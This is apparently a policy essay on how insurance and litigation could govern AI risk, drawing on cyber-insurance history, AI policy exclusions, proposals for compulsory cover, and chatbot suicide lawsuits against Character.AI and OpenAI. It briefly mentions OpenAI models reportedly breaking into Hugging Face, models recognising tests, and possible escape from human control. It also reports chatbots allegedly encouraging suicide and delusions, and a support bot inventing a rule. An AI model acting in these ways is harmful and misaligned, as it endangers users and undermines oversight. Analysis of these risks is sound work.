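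Even this protection is uncertain, so many lawyers prefer to have nothing in writing. One said investigators used to write a report in about 75% of cases, but after a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report, they wrote none in at least 75% of cases. Another interviewee recalled a long argument over whether a report could call a server "vulnerable". One of the largest US cyber insurers saw an investigator's report in fewer than 5% of its claims.

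Insurers have accepted this partly because they would have to pay if a report helped someone win a lawsuit. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods quote an underwriter who redesigned their company's approach to ransomware after heavy losses in 2020. The underwriter said the new approach came "from my understanding and not from real data".

These two papers draw on overlapping interviews, so they aren't independent evidence. The interviewees also disagreed about how much harm the secrecy did. Most of the lawyers thought clients were as likely to follow spoken advice as written advice, and one insurer had drafted a policy that would oblige customers to share investigators' reports. But an insurer can't learn from spoken advice to one company which precautions failed across thousands of claims. Ramakrishnan's worry that lawsuits would discourage AI developers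 from recording dangers has a clear precedent here.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping investigators' reports out of court while requiring companies to disclose specific evidence about each attack. Companies could then investigate candidly, and victims would still have evidence to use in a lawsuit. This would need legislation, because an insurer that demanded the same evidence could lose customers to one that didn't.

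### NotPetya and the war exclusion

In 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread around the world through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. Western governments blamed the Russian military. The software infected 10,000 machines at the drug company Merck within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Merck Cyberattack Damages Don't Fall Within Policy Exclusion for Hostile/Warlike Action* (2023).

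Merck claimed more than $1.4 billion for damage from the NotPetya cyberattack under property insurance policies that covered "all risks". Its insurers refused to pay, because the policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action" by a government. A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck. According to DAC Beachcroft's *Merck prevails on war clause appeal* (2023), he thought it critical that the exclusion didn't mention cyberattacks, although both sides knew about them. In May 2023 an appeals court also rejected the insurers' argument. By then many insurers had settled, and Sams's *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn't Apply to NotPetya Attack* (2023) put the amount still in dispute at about $699 million. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024. The food company Mondelez had already settled a similar $100 million dispute with its insurer, Zurich.

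NotPetya alarmed insurers because it hit many companies at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will rarely pay more than $130 million, so it can safely charge $150 million in total. But if all the customers use the same software and the 1% is the chance that this software fails, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one. Its average cost is still $100 million a year, but one bad year would use up nearly 67 years of premiums.

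Insurers responded mainly by limiting what they might have to pay. K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023) reported that insurers were proposing new war exclusions after the Merck ruling. Schwarcz and Wolff say that many cyber insurers now exclude government-backed attacks or attacks on critical infrastructure, and strictly limit how much cover they sell. These limits are a sensible way to stay solvent, but they leave insurers with little reason to help prevent attacks they won't have to pay for.

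*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives a more favourable account. Insured losses from NotPetya were about $3 billion, yet US cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year, less than in previous years. Trout takes this as a sign that insurers had priced in the risk of such attacks. But Merck claimed under its property policies, so the 32.4% probably doesn't include its claim. Property insurers had apparently taken on the risk without realising it.

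### What happened after the ransomware losses

The best evidence that insurers can set standards is their response to ransomware. Nearly all cyber insurers began requiring multi-factor authentication within about a year, according to a Risk Placement Services market report summarised in Insurance Insider US's *RPS*. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Trout adds that insurers agreed on requiring software that watches each computer for signs of an attack. Some now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on questionnaires. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though he did this research before he joined.

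Insurers can evidently spread a precaution quickly once they have lost enough money. But multi-factor authentication was already well known. Security experts had recommended it for years, and it was on the insurers' own questionnaires. An AI insurer would have no equally obvious precaution to require. Schwarcz and Wolff see little agreement on how to make AI systems safe beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing.

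Insurers have also enforced their requirements unevenly. In the first half of 2025, 45% of new cyber claims resulted from remote-access systems without multi-factor authentication, according to a presentation reported by WeLiveSecurity, a security company's blog. Insurers were supposed to learn about such weaknesses from claims, but several years after multi-factor authentication became a standard requirement, they were still covering companies that didn't fully meet it.

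It is difficult to tell whether the new requirements reduced the number of attacks. Insurers' loss ratio, the share of premiums they pay out in claims, rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 and then returned to its earlier level. Trout attributes the rise to the pandemic, when companies hurriedly moved to remote work. Price increases could explain much of the later fall. An insurer that pays $70 million in claims on $100 million of premiums has a loss ratio of 70%. If it doubles its prices, keeps its customers and pays the same claims, the ratio falls to 35%.

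US prices have since fallen, with eight consecutive quarters of cuts up to early 2026, according to figures from the ratings agency AM Best cited in *No MFA, No Policy*, a blog post by Secret Double Octopus, which sells authentication tools. The loss ratio rose to 53% over the same period, which cheaper policies could explain even if attacks were no more common. According to the post, insurers have kept their security requirements while cutting prices. If so, competition has weakened those requirements less than Schwarcz and Wolff feared.

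The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry think tank, says the evidence suggests that insurers do influence their customers' security. It also cites a study in which 92% of the potentially covered losses that customers reported were covered, but that figure measures compensation rather than security. Woods and colleagues found more support for the idea that insurers help after an attack, by giving small companies quick access to investigators at a typical discount of 30%. This limits the damage when a company can recover, but it would be much less useful after an irreversible AI catastrophe.

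### Which AI risks look like hacking

Insurers should do better with some AI systems than they did with computer security. *Managing AI Risks* (Wolff, 2026) gives the example of self-driving cars. Crashes are frequent and hard to hide, and people report nearly all of them to an insurer, so insurers could learn which software fails at night or on badly marked roads. Disinformation is much harder to insure against, because it is hard to tell who was harmed or whether AI wrote a particular message.

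The risks from frontier models look more like those from hacking. Companies have little reason to publicise their failures, and a business that suffers a cyberattack may never learn that AI helped write the malicious code. The technology changes quickly, so past claims may be of little use in predicting future ones. Thousands of businesses rely on the same few models, so one flaw could affect many of an insurer's customers at once, as NotPetya did. Some insurers are already excluding AI from their policies.

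Trout points out some advantages that AI insurers would have. Many AI failures are accidents, with no attacker adapting to each new defence, and testers can attack a live model cheaply to see how it fails. Such testing is useful for finding ordinary faults, but less useful when a model recognises that it is being tested. There are also few enough frontier developers for an insurer to send engineers to each one, which would be impractical with millions of small businesses. But so few customers won't produce many claims to learn from.

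He also argues that crude pricing is better than none. If premiums rise as a company deploys its models more widely, the company has a reason to expand more slowly. But a premium based only on scale of deployment would discourage a careful developer as much as a reckless one, and neither would save money by making its models safer.

Strict liability might reduce the secrecy that hampered cyber insurers, because a frank report would do the company less damage. Trout cites the laws of the 1910s that made American employers responsible for workplace injuries. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Other changes in industry may explain part of that fall, and factory injuries were common and visible, unlike AI catastrophes. Still, the employer liability laws are a more encouraging precedent than cyber insurance for anyone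 who wants strict liability for everyday harms.

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should require companies to report AI incidents and to test and audit their systems. They admit that choosing the right safeguards will be as hard for regulators as it is for insurers, but regulators can collect information without knowing which safeguards work. Congress did not pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks until 2022, 20 years after California's law on personal data. They think insurers would understand cyber risks much better today if reporting had started earlier.

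A reporting rule for AI would also have to require companies to investigate and write down what they find. One regulator told Woods and colleagues that he had mostly stopped asking for reports on cyberattacks, because usually nobody had written one.

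## Insurance for AI developers

Insurers may already have to pay for AI losses they never considered, which the industry calls "silent" cover. Most businesses buy commercial general liability insurance, which pays when they injure someone or damage someone else's property, and many also insure themselves against professional mistakes. Few of these policies mention AI. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, brokers expected existing policies to pay for most of the kinds of AI loss that had occurred by 2025, and courts tend to interpret unclear wording in the customer's favour.

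In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 insurers had no duty to defend Meta against thousands of claims that it had negligently designed its social media to be addictive. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) treats the ruling as a warning to businesses that assume their insurance covers AI.

### Exclusions from ordinary policies

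In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, released three optional exclusions for generative AI, described in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. One of the narrower versions removes cover only for that last category, and the other removes cover for injury and damage from a company's products or finished work. If a shop's chatbot wrongly told a customer that two cleaning products were safe to mix, and the fumes put her in hospital, the shop's insurer could refuse to pay under the broadest exclusion.

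The insurer W.R. Berkley has written a broader exclusion, covering "any actual or alleged use" of AI, for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. Allen objects that a plaintiff could remove a defendant's cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint. An accountant who had never used a chatbot might lose her insurance because a client alleged that she had.

Allen wrote his paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, with funding from Fathom, a nonprofit that wants governments to license private AI auditors. He counts more than 60 insurance groups, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG, that have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from their coverage. Regulators have approved over 80% of the requests.

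An insurer with permission to use an exclusion may not use it. AIG has said it has no current plans to. In July, Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted the exclusions he helped write. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still didn't address AI. It therefore seems early to call this a retreat, as Allen does, though he may turn out to be right after the next round of renewals. The law firm Fenwick already finds exclusions more common than explicit promises to cover AI.

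Allen also reproduces a chart from the Geneva Association that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of corporate insurance. The chart marks about 80% of the combinations as excluded. That figure exaggerates the gap in coverage because it includes combinations that nobody expects to be covered, such as a patent dispute under an employment policy. When the association published the chart in October 2025, general liability and product liability policies still covered injuries from faulty AI, and the ISO exclusions would change those policies.

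Insurers had become more nervous by the autumn of 2026. In Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026), Michelle Worrall of the cyber insurer Resilience said many had "really tapped their brakes" after OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. She expected their policy wording on AI to keep changing. Verisk was already drafting exclusions for AI agents, which act on their own instead of only producing text or images.

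However, insurers also face commercial pressure to keep covering AI. Global prices for cyber insurance fell for the 13th quarter in a row, so insurers that exclude too much may lose customers to less cautious rivals. Phillips (2026), in *Viewpoint*, cites a McKinsey finding that 88% of organisations regularly use AI, and an exclusion for any use of it could make a policy nearly worthless to them. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh makes money by arranging insurance, so it has an interest in keeping AI insurable.

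### Specialised cover

A few insurers sell policies written for AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered one that pays if a model performs worse than an agreed standard, such as a maximum error rate. Armilla covers up to $25 million per customer in losses from inaccurate or underperforming AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million in coverage. AXA XL covers some companies that develop or run their own generative models, but not businesses that only use a service such as ChatGPT. Those businesses are harder to insure because neither they nor the insurer can inspect the model.

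Allen cites a Geneva Association survey in which over 90% of corporate insurance buyers saw a need for AI cover, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Brokers have found it harder to get buyers to pay. In *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance* (Snape, 2026), Neil Kessler, head of the broker CRC Specialty, says businesses recognise the danger but may not budget for cover until somebody suffers a serious loss. If he is right, voluntary insurance will do little to prevent the first disaster.

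### How frontier developers protect themselves

OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks. Allen takes this figure from the Financial Times, which relied on people familiar with the policy. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case, and has reportedly considered using investors' money for future settlements. The settlement was five times OpenAI's reported cover, but the case was about training data, so it isn't evidence of what a safety failure would cost.

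Both companies have also explored captives, which are insurance companies owned by the firms they insure. A captive can reduce its owner's taxes and give the owner access to reinsurers, which insure other insurers. If the captive keeps the risk, the owner still funds the claims.

Developers also limit what their customers can recover. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A clinic that pays $200,000 a year for a model and loses $5 million because of the model's mistakes could recover at most $200,000. Developers often make an exception for claims that a model's output infringes someone's copyright. These contracts don't bind people who aren't parties to them, so an injured patient could still sue the developer directly, but would have to show that it was legally responsible.

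The companies best able to make AI models safer have transferred much of the liability for harm to businesses that can't inspect the models, and those businesses' insurers are now considering whether to stop covering that liability.

### When insurance makes accidents less likely

Cristian Trout, who wrote *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), has a professional interest in the answer. He works for AIUC, which sells cover for small and medium accidents. Two nonprofit research organisations supported the paper, and he states that AIUC did not fund it. Some of his conclusions are inconvenient for his employer, including that there is little reason to make companies buy such cover.

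Insurance creates moral hazard, but the insurer's inspections, requirements and discounts can also make the company safer. Insurance reduces harm only if the second effect is larger. Suppose a developer causes $100 million of expected harm a year, and buying insurance makes it less careful, which adds $20 million. An insurer whose engineers prevent $50 million of harm brings the total down to $70 million. An insurer that relies on a questionnaire and prevents only $5 million leaves the total at $115 million, which is more than the developer would cause without insurance.

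An insurer can do little to improve a company that already takes the right amount of care. Trout therefore expects insurance to help little where customers punish mistakes themselves. Haykel describes such a case from April 2025, when a support chatbot at the software company Cursor invented a rule that customers could use only one device per subscription. Many customers cancelled, and Cursor apologised and gave refunds.

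Trout sees more room for improvement where the victims are strangers and the accident is rare and severe. He thinks developers neglect such risks because they are racing for market share, safety research also helps competitors, and one company's disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation. They may also expect the government to rescue them. Start-up founders tend to be overconfident, while an insurer with no share in the profits would judge the risk more soberly.

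Several conditions affect whether an insurer uses this opportunity. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million receive far more attention than smaller ones. He finds that specialists do better than general insurers, and mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders, do better than insurers owned by outside investors. Insurers with little competition invest more in prevention, because rivals can't copy what they learn and undercut them. Clear, strict liability also helps, because when a company can escape liability by arguing that it was careful, its insurer may find it cheaper to hire good lawyers than to prevent accidents.

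Insurers struggle when injuries appear decades later, when criminals cause the harm, or when technology changes quickly. The size and specialisation of frontier AI developers suit insurance fairly well, since a few large companies build the models. But the risk of criminal misuse and the fast pace of change make frontier AI hard to insure.

Pollution insurance provides some evidence for this framework. The studies Trout reviews suggest that cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes makes companies more careless, while cover for severe accidents such as oil spills and leaking waste tanks seems to make them safer. These results may not carry over to AI, because an insurer can test a tank for leaks and knows what a sound tank looks like.

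### Whether developers could pay $20 billion

To decide whether developers are judgment-proof, Trout assumed a liability of about $20 billion, the most he thinks insurers could feasibly cover for one company. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, appear to cover a few billion dollars each, and some companies hold several. American property and liability insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in spare capital, but that capital also has to support all their other policies.

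Using figures from mid-2025, he concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay $20 billion, since their net assets were in the hundreds of billions. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic were uncertain cases, because they might have to raise the money from investors right after causing a disaster.

Trout put Anthropic's annualised revenue (the latest month multiplied by 12) at about $2 billion and cited OpenAI's forecast of $13 billion for 2025. By July 2026, the two companies' combined annualised revenue had reached $100 billion, according to Benjamin Todd (October 2026) in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. A $20 billion bill would equal about ten weeks of that revenue. Revenue isn't profit, and customers might leave after a disaster, but both companies now look much more able to pay than when Trout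 was writing.

He was surprised to find that inability to pay was not the main problem, since both he and Gabriel Weil had argued that it was. He doubts that the chief executives of OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

But Trout chose $20 billion because insurers could cover that much, not as an estimate of what an AI catastrophe would cost. A developer that can pay $20 billion may still be unable to pay $200 billion. His finding also weakens one argument for insurance, because if developers can already pay for everything insurers would cover, the policies add little money for victims. Most of the policies' value then depends on whether insurers can make AI safer.

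### Two ways to make insurance compulsory

Developers won't buy enough catastrophe cover voluntarily, in Trout's view, so he compares two laws that would require it.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Mostly frequent, smaller accidents | Specified catastrophes only |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
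| Exclusions | Allowed | Not allowed for harms such as biological attacks or the failure of critical infrastructure |
| Permitted insurers | Any, including captives | Financially strong insurers, but no pure captives |

He expects the broad law to achieve very little. Several insurers would compete to sell small policies that exclude catastrophes, and they would wait to learn the risks from claims. The largest technology companies would use pure captives, which insure only their owner, so no outsider would examine their work.

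The narrow law would force someone to study the worst risks in advance, but it would also require insurance that nobody sells. Trout estimates from his conversations with insurers that a few might cover up to several hundred million dollars. The yearly premium would be 6% to 10% of the maximum payout, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. Trout expects insurers to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. Even if they agreed to cover $2 billion at 10%, each developer would pay $200 million a year.

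One proposal is for the government to encourage AI developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, as nuclear reactor owners did to insure their plants. If the developers didn't, the government could make insurance companies form an association to offer the cover jointly. A mutual would return any surplus to its members, and it could borrow their engineers. As the only insurer of this risk, it would also have good reason to pay for safety research that no single developer would fund.

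The ban on captives makes sense, but a mutual has a milder version of the same problem, because its customers own it. Each developer would want the mutual to inspect its rivals strictly, since their accidents would cost it money, but would also want low premiums and few demands on itself. Trout would require the mutual to have a high financial strength rating, to help it resist pressure to charge too little. But that rating measures an insurer's ability to pay claims, and a mutual could easily earn a high one while requiring too little safety work from its members.

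The government would also have to ensure that insurers offered the cover before making it compulsory. Otherwise the law would stop frontier development, which some people would welcome but Trout would not.

### Making competitors share the bill

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Benjamin Gil Friedman proposes that other frontier developers pay any damages the responsible company can't. Suppose five developers have $50 billion each and one causes $150 billion of damage. That developer would pay its entire $50 billion, and the other four might pay $25 billion each.

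That bill may not persuade any of them to police a reckless competitor alone. If a rival has a 0.1% chance each year of causing this disaster, its expected cost to each of the other four is $25 million a year. Suppose inspecting the rival would halve the risk and cost $20 million a year. One company acting alone would save only $12.5 million, so it wouldn't pay for the inspections. Together the four would save $50 million, so they should fund the inspections jointly, if they can agree how to split the cost and competition law lets them.

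Trout thinks shared liability would make this common interest clearer but might not overcome the difficulty of acting on it. He points out that American reactor owners had a similar duty but did not set up INPO until after Three Mile Island. He prefers a mutual insurer because its members would pay every year, before anything went wrong, and would vote on who ran it.

A coalition report from July 2026 combines these ideas. Its 37 authors came from AIUC, the broker Aon, two large insurers, Anthropic, OpenAI and the research organisation RAND. Allen describes their plan as about $500 million of private insurance, then an industry-funded pool of perhaps a few tens of billions of dollars, with the federal government backing both. The plan resembles the nuclear scheme and would likewise leave the public with much of the cost of the worst disasters.

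### Whether insurers can define careful AI development

Even if liability replaces safety standards, someone still has to work out which precautions developers should take. The insurer AIUC has begun to do this with AIUC-1, a standard for the safety and reliability of AI agents. Companies must meet the standard to buy AIUC's insurance, and outside evaluators test them every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026. An insurer can therefore write a standard and make its customers follow it. Whether those customers have fewer accidents will only be clear after years of claims, and a standard for business agents may not help much with a model that could design a pathogen.

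Catastrophes produce too few claims for insurers to learn from. Suppose five developers operate for five years without a catastrophe. That record is reasonably consistent with any yearly risk per company from almost zero to about 11%, since even at 11% there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no catastrophe in that time. The fair yearly price of a $2 billion policy could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to more than $200 million. With a range that wide, an insurer can't tell whether a new precaution deserves a discount.

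Smaller losses are more common, but they vary enormously in size. Allen lists an Air Canada refund dispute worth 812 Canadian dollars, a $25 million fraud in which criminals used fake video of an engineering firm's executives, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. An average of those figures would be almost useless to an insurer for predicting its next claim.

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated. They noted that existing policies were already paying some claims, and expected a specialised market to develop as it had for cyber insurance. They are probably right about everyday accidents, because insurers will see thousands of chatbot errors and can adjust their prices. It's less clear how insurers would learn to price an accident that happens only once.

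Several developers might also have accidents at the same time, because they use similar methods and the same attack may work against several models. European rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Suppose a mutual insurer covers five developers for $2 billion each, and each has a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. If their accidents are unrelated, $2 billion of capital would be enough, because the chance of two or more claims in a year is only about 0.1%. The insurer would need $10 billion if a single cause would lead to claims from all five at once, and nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

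The models also change faster than insurers can study them. A developer may release several during a one-year policy, and some of the most dangerous models are available only to approved users. According to Allen, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers couldn't properly evaluate frontier models and had to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

Trout accepts that pricing is a serious challenge, but replies that a government agency would struggle with it too. He adds that insurers don't need exact prices to demand precautions. For example, they could refuse to cover a developer that lacked certain protections against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material an AI system reads. A mutual could also use its members' experts.

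The comparison with government is fair, but it doesn't show that insurers can supply the missing standard. To make a precaution a condition of cover, an insurer has to know that it works. It can test a defence against prompt injection by running the attack, but nobody can test in the same way whether a model would try to escape human control after release. Engineers borrowed from developers would help, but they would bring the developers' blind spots as well as their knowledge.

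In a review of other catastrophes, Trout finds that insurers have priced nuclear accidents and, under life insurance, pandemic deaths reasonably well, but were unprepared for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the business losses from Covid lockdowns. He concludes that insurers can handle dangers they have identified, even with very uncertain estimates, and recommends that the law require them to search systematically for new ones. This is sensible advice, but insurers started to model terrorism seriously only after they had paid for a disaster, and some AI disasters may leave no opportunity to adapt afterwards.

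Under a negligence rule, a mutual insurer that covered every frontier developer would have a reason not to find better precautions, because each discovery could raise the standard of care that all its members had to meet. Trout raises this objection himself and recommends strict liability, which would remove the problem. But courts would then not need to define due care, so the insurer would use its standard only to decide who gets cover and at what price.

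Even the most capable insurer would have limited money at stake. At $10 million per life, the $2 billion policy in Trout's proposal would compensate for 200 deaths, and $20 billion would compensate for 2,000. An insurer with a $2 billion limit loses the same amount whether an accident kills 200 people or 2 million, so it has no financial reason to look harder for risks of the larger accident. Trout agrees that no commercial insurer could cover human extinction, but he argues that precautions against smaller catastrophes should also make extinction less likely. He also argues that, beyond a certain level of damage, the prospect of even greater damage probably doesn't make companies put more effort into safety. Both claims are plausible, but there is little evidence for either.

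## How courts are setting a standard of care in chatbot lawsuits

When neither a regulator nor an insurer has defined careful behaviour, a court has to define it after someone gets hurt. Courts rarely have the figures that Learned Hand's formula needs, so judges and juries look at what other companies do, what experts recommend and what the defendant's own rules required. Families have been asking courts to define careful behaviour for chatbots since October 2024. By early December 2026, no jury verdict had been reported in a case about a chatbot user's suicide.

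### The tugs without radios

In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank one barge from each tow. Radio broadcasts had forecast the storm, and some other tugs took shelter, but these two had no working radio. In the appeal court's opinion in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand found that only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios. He held the tugs' owner responsible anyway, because a reliable set cost little and would have saved the barges. He wrote that an industry's custom is usually good evidence of reasonable care, but that a whole industry can lag behind, and some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

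Lawyers can disagree even about what the custom is. The trial judge in the same case had found that almost all coastal tugs had radios, which would have made this an ordinary case of a company doing less than its competitors.

*The T.J. Hooper* lets a court require more care than AI companies currently take, but the plaintiff still has to identify a precaution that was available and affordable at the time, as the radio was in that case. Plaintiffs usually do this through expert witnesses. An engineer might testify that a chatbot company already had software that detected suicidal messages and could have used it to end a conversation. Judges can exclude experts whose methods are unreliable, so a plaintiff will struggle where the field has no accepted way to measure a danger.

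US courts also generally let jurors see a company's own safety rules, but breaking those rules doesn't automatically prove negligence. If it did, a company with ambitious rules would be worse off than one with no written rules. Jurors may still find it hard to excuse a company that ignored its own warnings.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using the Character.AI app in April 2023. He talked mostly to chatbots imitating characters from *Game of Thrones*, and according to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the chatbots. In October 2024, Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

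In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of the case on 21 May 2025. The defendants had argued that the app was a service rather than a product, and that the US Constitution protected the chatbots' words as speech. At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and decides only whether it would justify a lawsuit.

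On the first point, Conway concluded that the app is a product for some purposes. Courts don't usually treat ideas or words as products, so Garcia couldn't use product liability to challenge what the characters expressed. But she could challenge design choices, such as not checking users' ages, not letting users exclude indecent content, and making the characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects. On the second point, she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

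Conway's distinction between design and expression would be difficult to apply at trial. She counted human mannerisms as design, and Garcia's examples included characters that typed "Uhm" to seem nervous. But a language model produces "Uhm" the same way it produces the rest of its text.

Garcia also claimed negligence. Conway held that Character Technologies owed users a duty of care because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control, but she did not say which precautions the duty required. For one claim, the court could use a rule legislators had already written instead of devising its own. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, breaking a safety statute can count as negligence in itself. Garcia relied on a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for children under 16, and Conway let the claim proceed.

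Google remained in the case partly because of its own caution. According to Garcia, the founders had built an earlier chatbot at Google, which refused to release it in 2021 because of its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that people might read too much into such a system's words. Conway held that internal reports like these could support a finding that Google knew the later product was defective. Garcia would have had less evidence if Google's researchers had never studied the problem, and Ramakrishnan worries that this gives companies a reason to avoid such research.

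The ruling is a preliminary decision by one trial judge, and other judges don't have to follow it, so UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* seems to go too far in describing it as part of a significant shift in judicial thinking. The law professor Eric Goldman suggested in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. A higher court could have settled the matter, but defendants have no automatic right to appeal immediately when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case, as the free-speech group FIRE points out in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

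In January 2026 the parties settled without disclosing the terms. No jury decided whether a careful company would have checked Sewell's age. Other developers couldn't learn what the failure had cost or compare it with the cost of prevention.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had become his "suicide coach" and isolated him from his family. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

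The Raines' complaint is specific about what OpenAI should have done. They want the company to verify users' ages, give parents controls over children's accounts, and alert parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts. They want ChatGPT to always refuse to discuss methods of suicide, and to end the conversation if the user persists. They also ask for warnings about psychological dependence and quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

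The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI could already have done much of this. According to the complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, but the conversations continued. ChatGPT also refused requests for copyrighted text, so OpenAI evidently knew how to program a firm refusal. If a jury accepted these claims, the flagging software would closely resemble the radio in *The T.J. Hooper*, except that OpenAI already had the software.

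OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also cited its terms of use, which required minors to have a parent's consent, so both sides rely on the company's written rules.

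In an amended complaint, the Raines focused on how those rules had changed. They say that OpenAI told its model in 2022 to refuse to discuss self-harm, and in May 2024 told it instead not to end such conversations. This could be strong evidence that OpenAI had abandoned a precaution, but it isn't obvious that the earlier rule was safer. A chatbot that stops replying may leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to, while one that keeps talking may make things worse, as the Raines say happened to Adam. If ending conversations would prevent ten deaths a year and cause four, a court applying Hand's test should require it, but if those numbers were reversed, ending them would be careless. Nobody has reliable figures, and a jury would probably have to choose between experts.

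It may be some time before a court sets a standard of care for chatbots. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Raine is one of these *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In April a federal judge let a separate suit over a murder and suicide continue alongside a related state case, according to Law360's page on *Emily Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*. That ruling was procedural and did not address what OpenAI should have done.

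| | *The T.J. Hooper* | Garcia | Raine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | March 1928 | February 2024 | April 2025 |
| Lawsuit | By 1931 | October 2024 | August 2025 |
| Ruling on what care required | July 1932 | None | None reported by December 2026 |
| Outcome | Tugs' owner liable | Settled, January 2026 | No verdict reported |

The tug case took more than four years, but radios changed little in that time. OpenAI has already released several successors to the model Adam used, so a verdict in 2027 or 2028 would concern a product that few people still use. The verdict would be most useful if the jury based it on something that outlasts a particular model, such as age checks or alerts to parents.

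### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had done so in June, and Texas followed on 23 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found large identical passages in the eight complaints from 14 October, which share the same lawyers. Because the states filed separately, courts could reach different conclusions from nearly the same text.

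The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. They say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Their evidence of false reassurance is the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings and OpenAI's unfulfilled promise to spend more of its computing power on safety research.

These suits rely mostly on consumer protection law, so a state can argue that OpenAI's statements were false without proving exactly how a careful company would have designed ChatGPT. That makes the suits easier to win in one respect, but a victory might do little to define the standard of care. Developers would learn not to promise more safety than they deliver, and they could comply by promising less. A company that did so would lose some sales, because parents and business customers want reassurance, but this would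 probably cost it less than redesigning its product.

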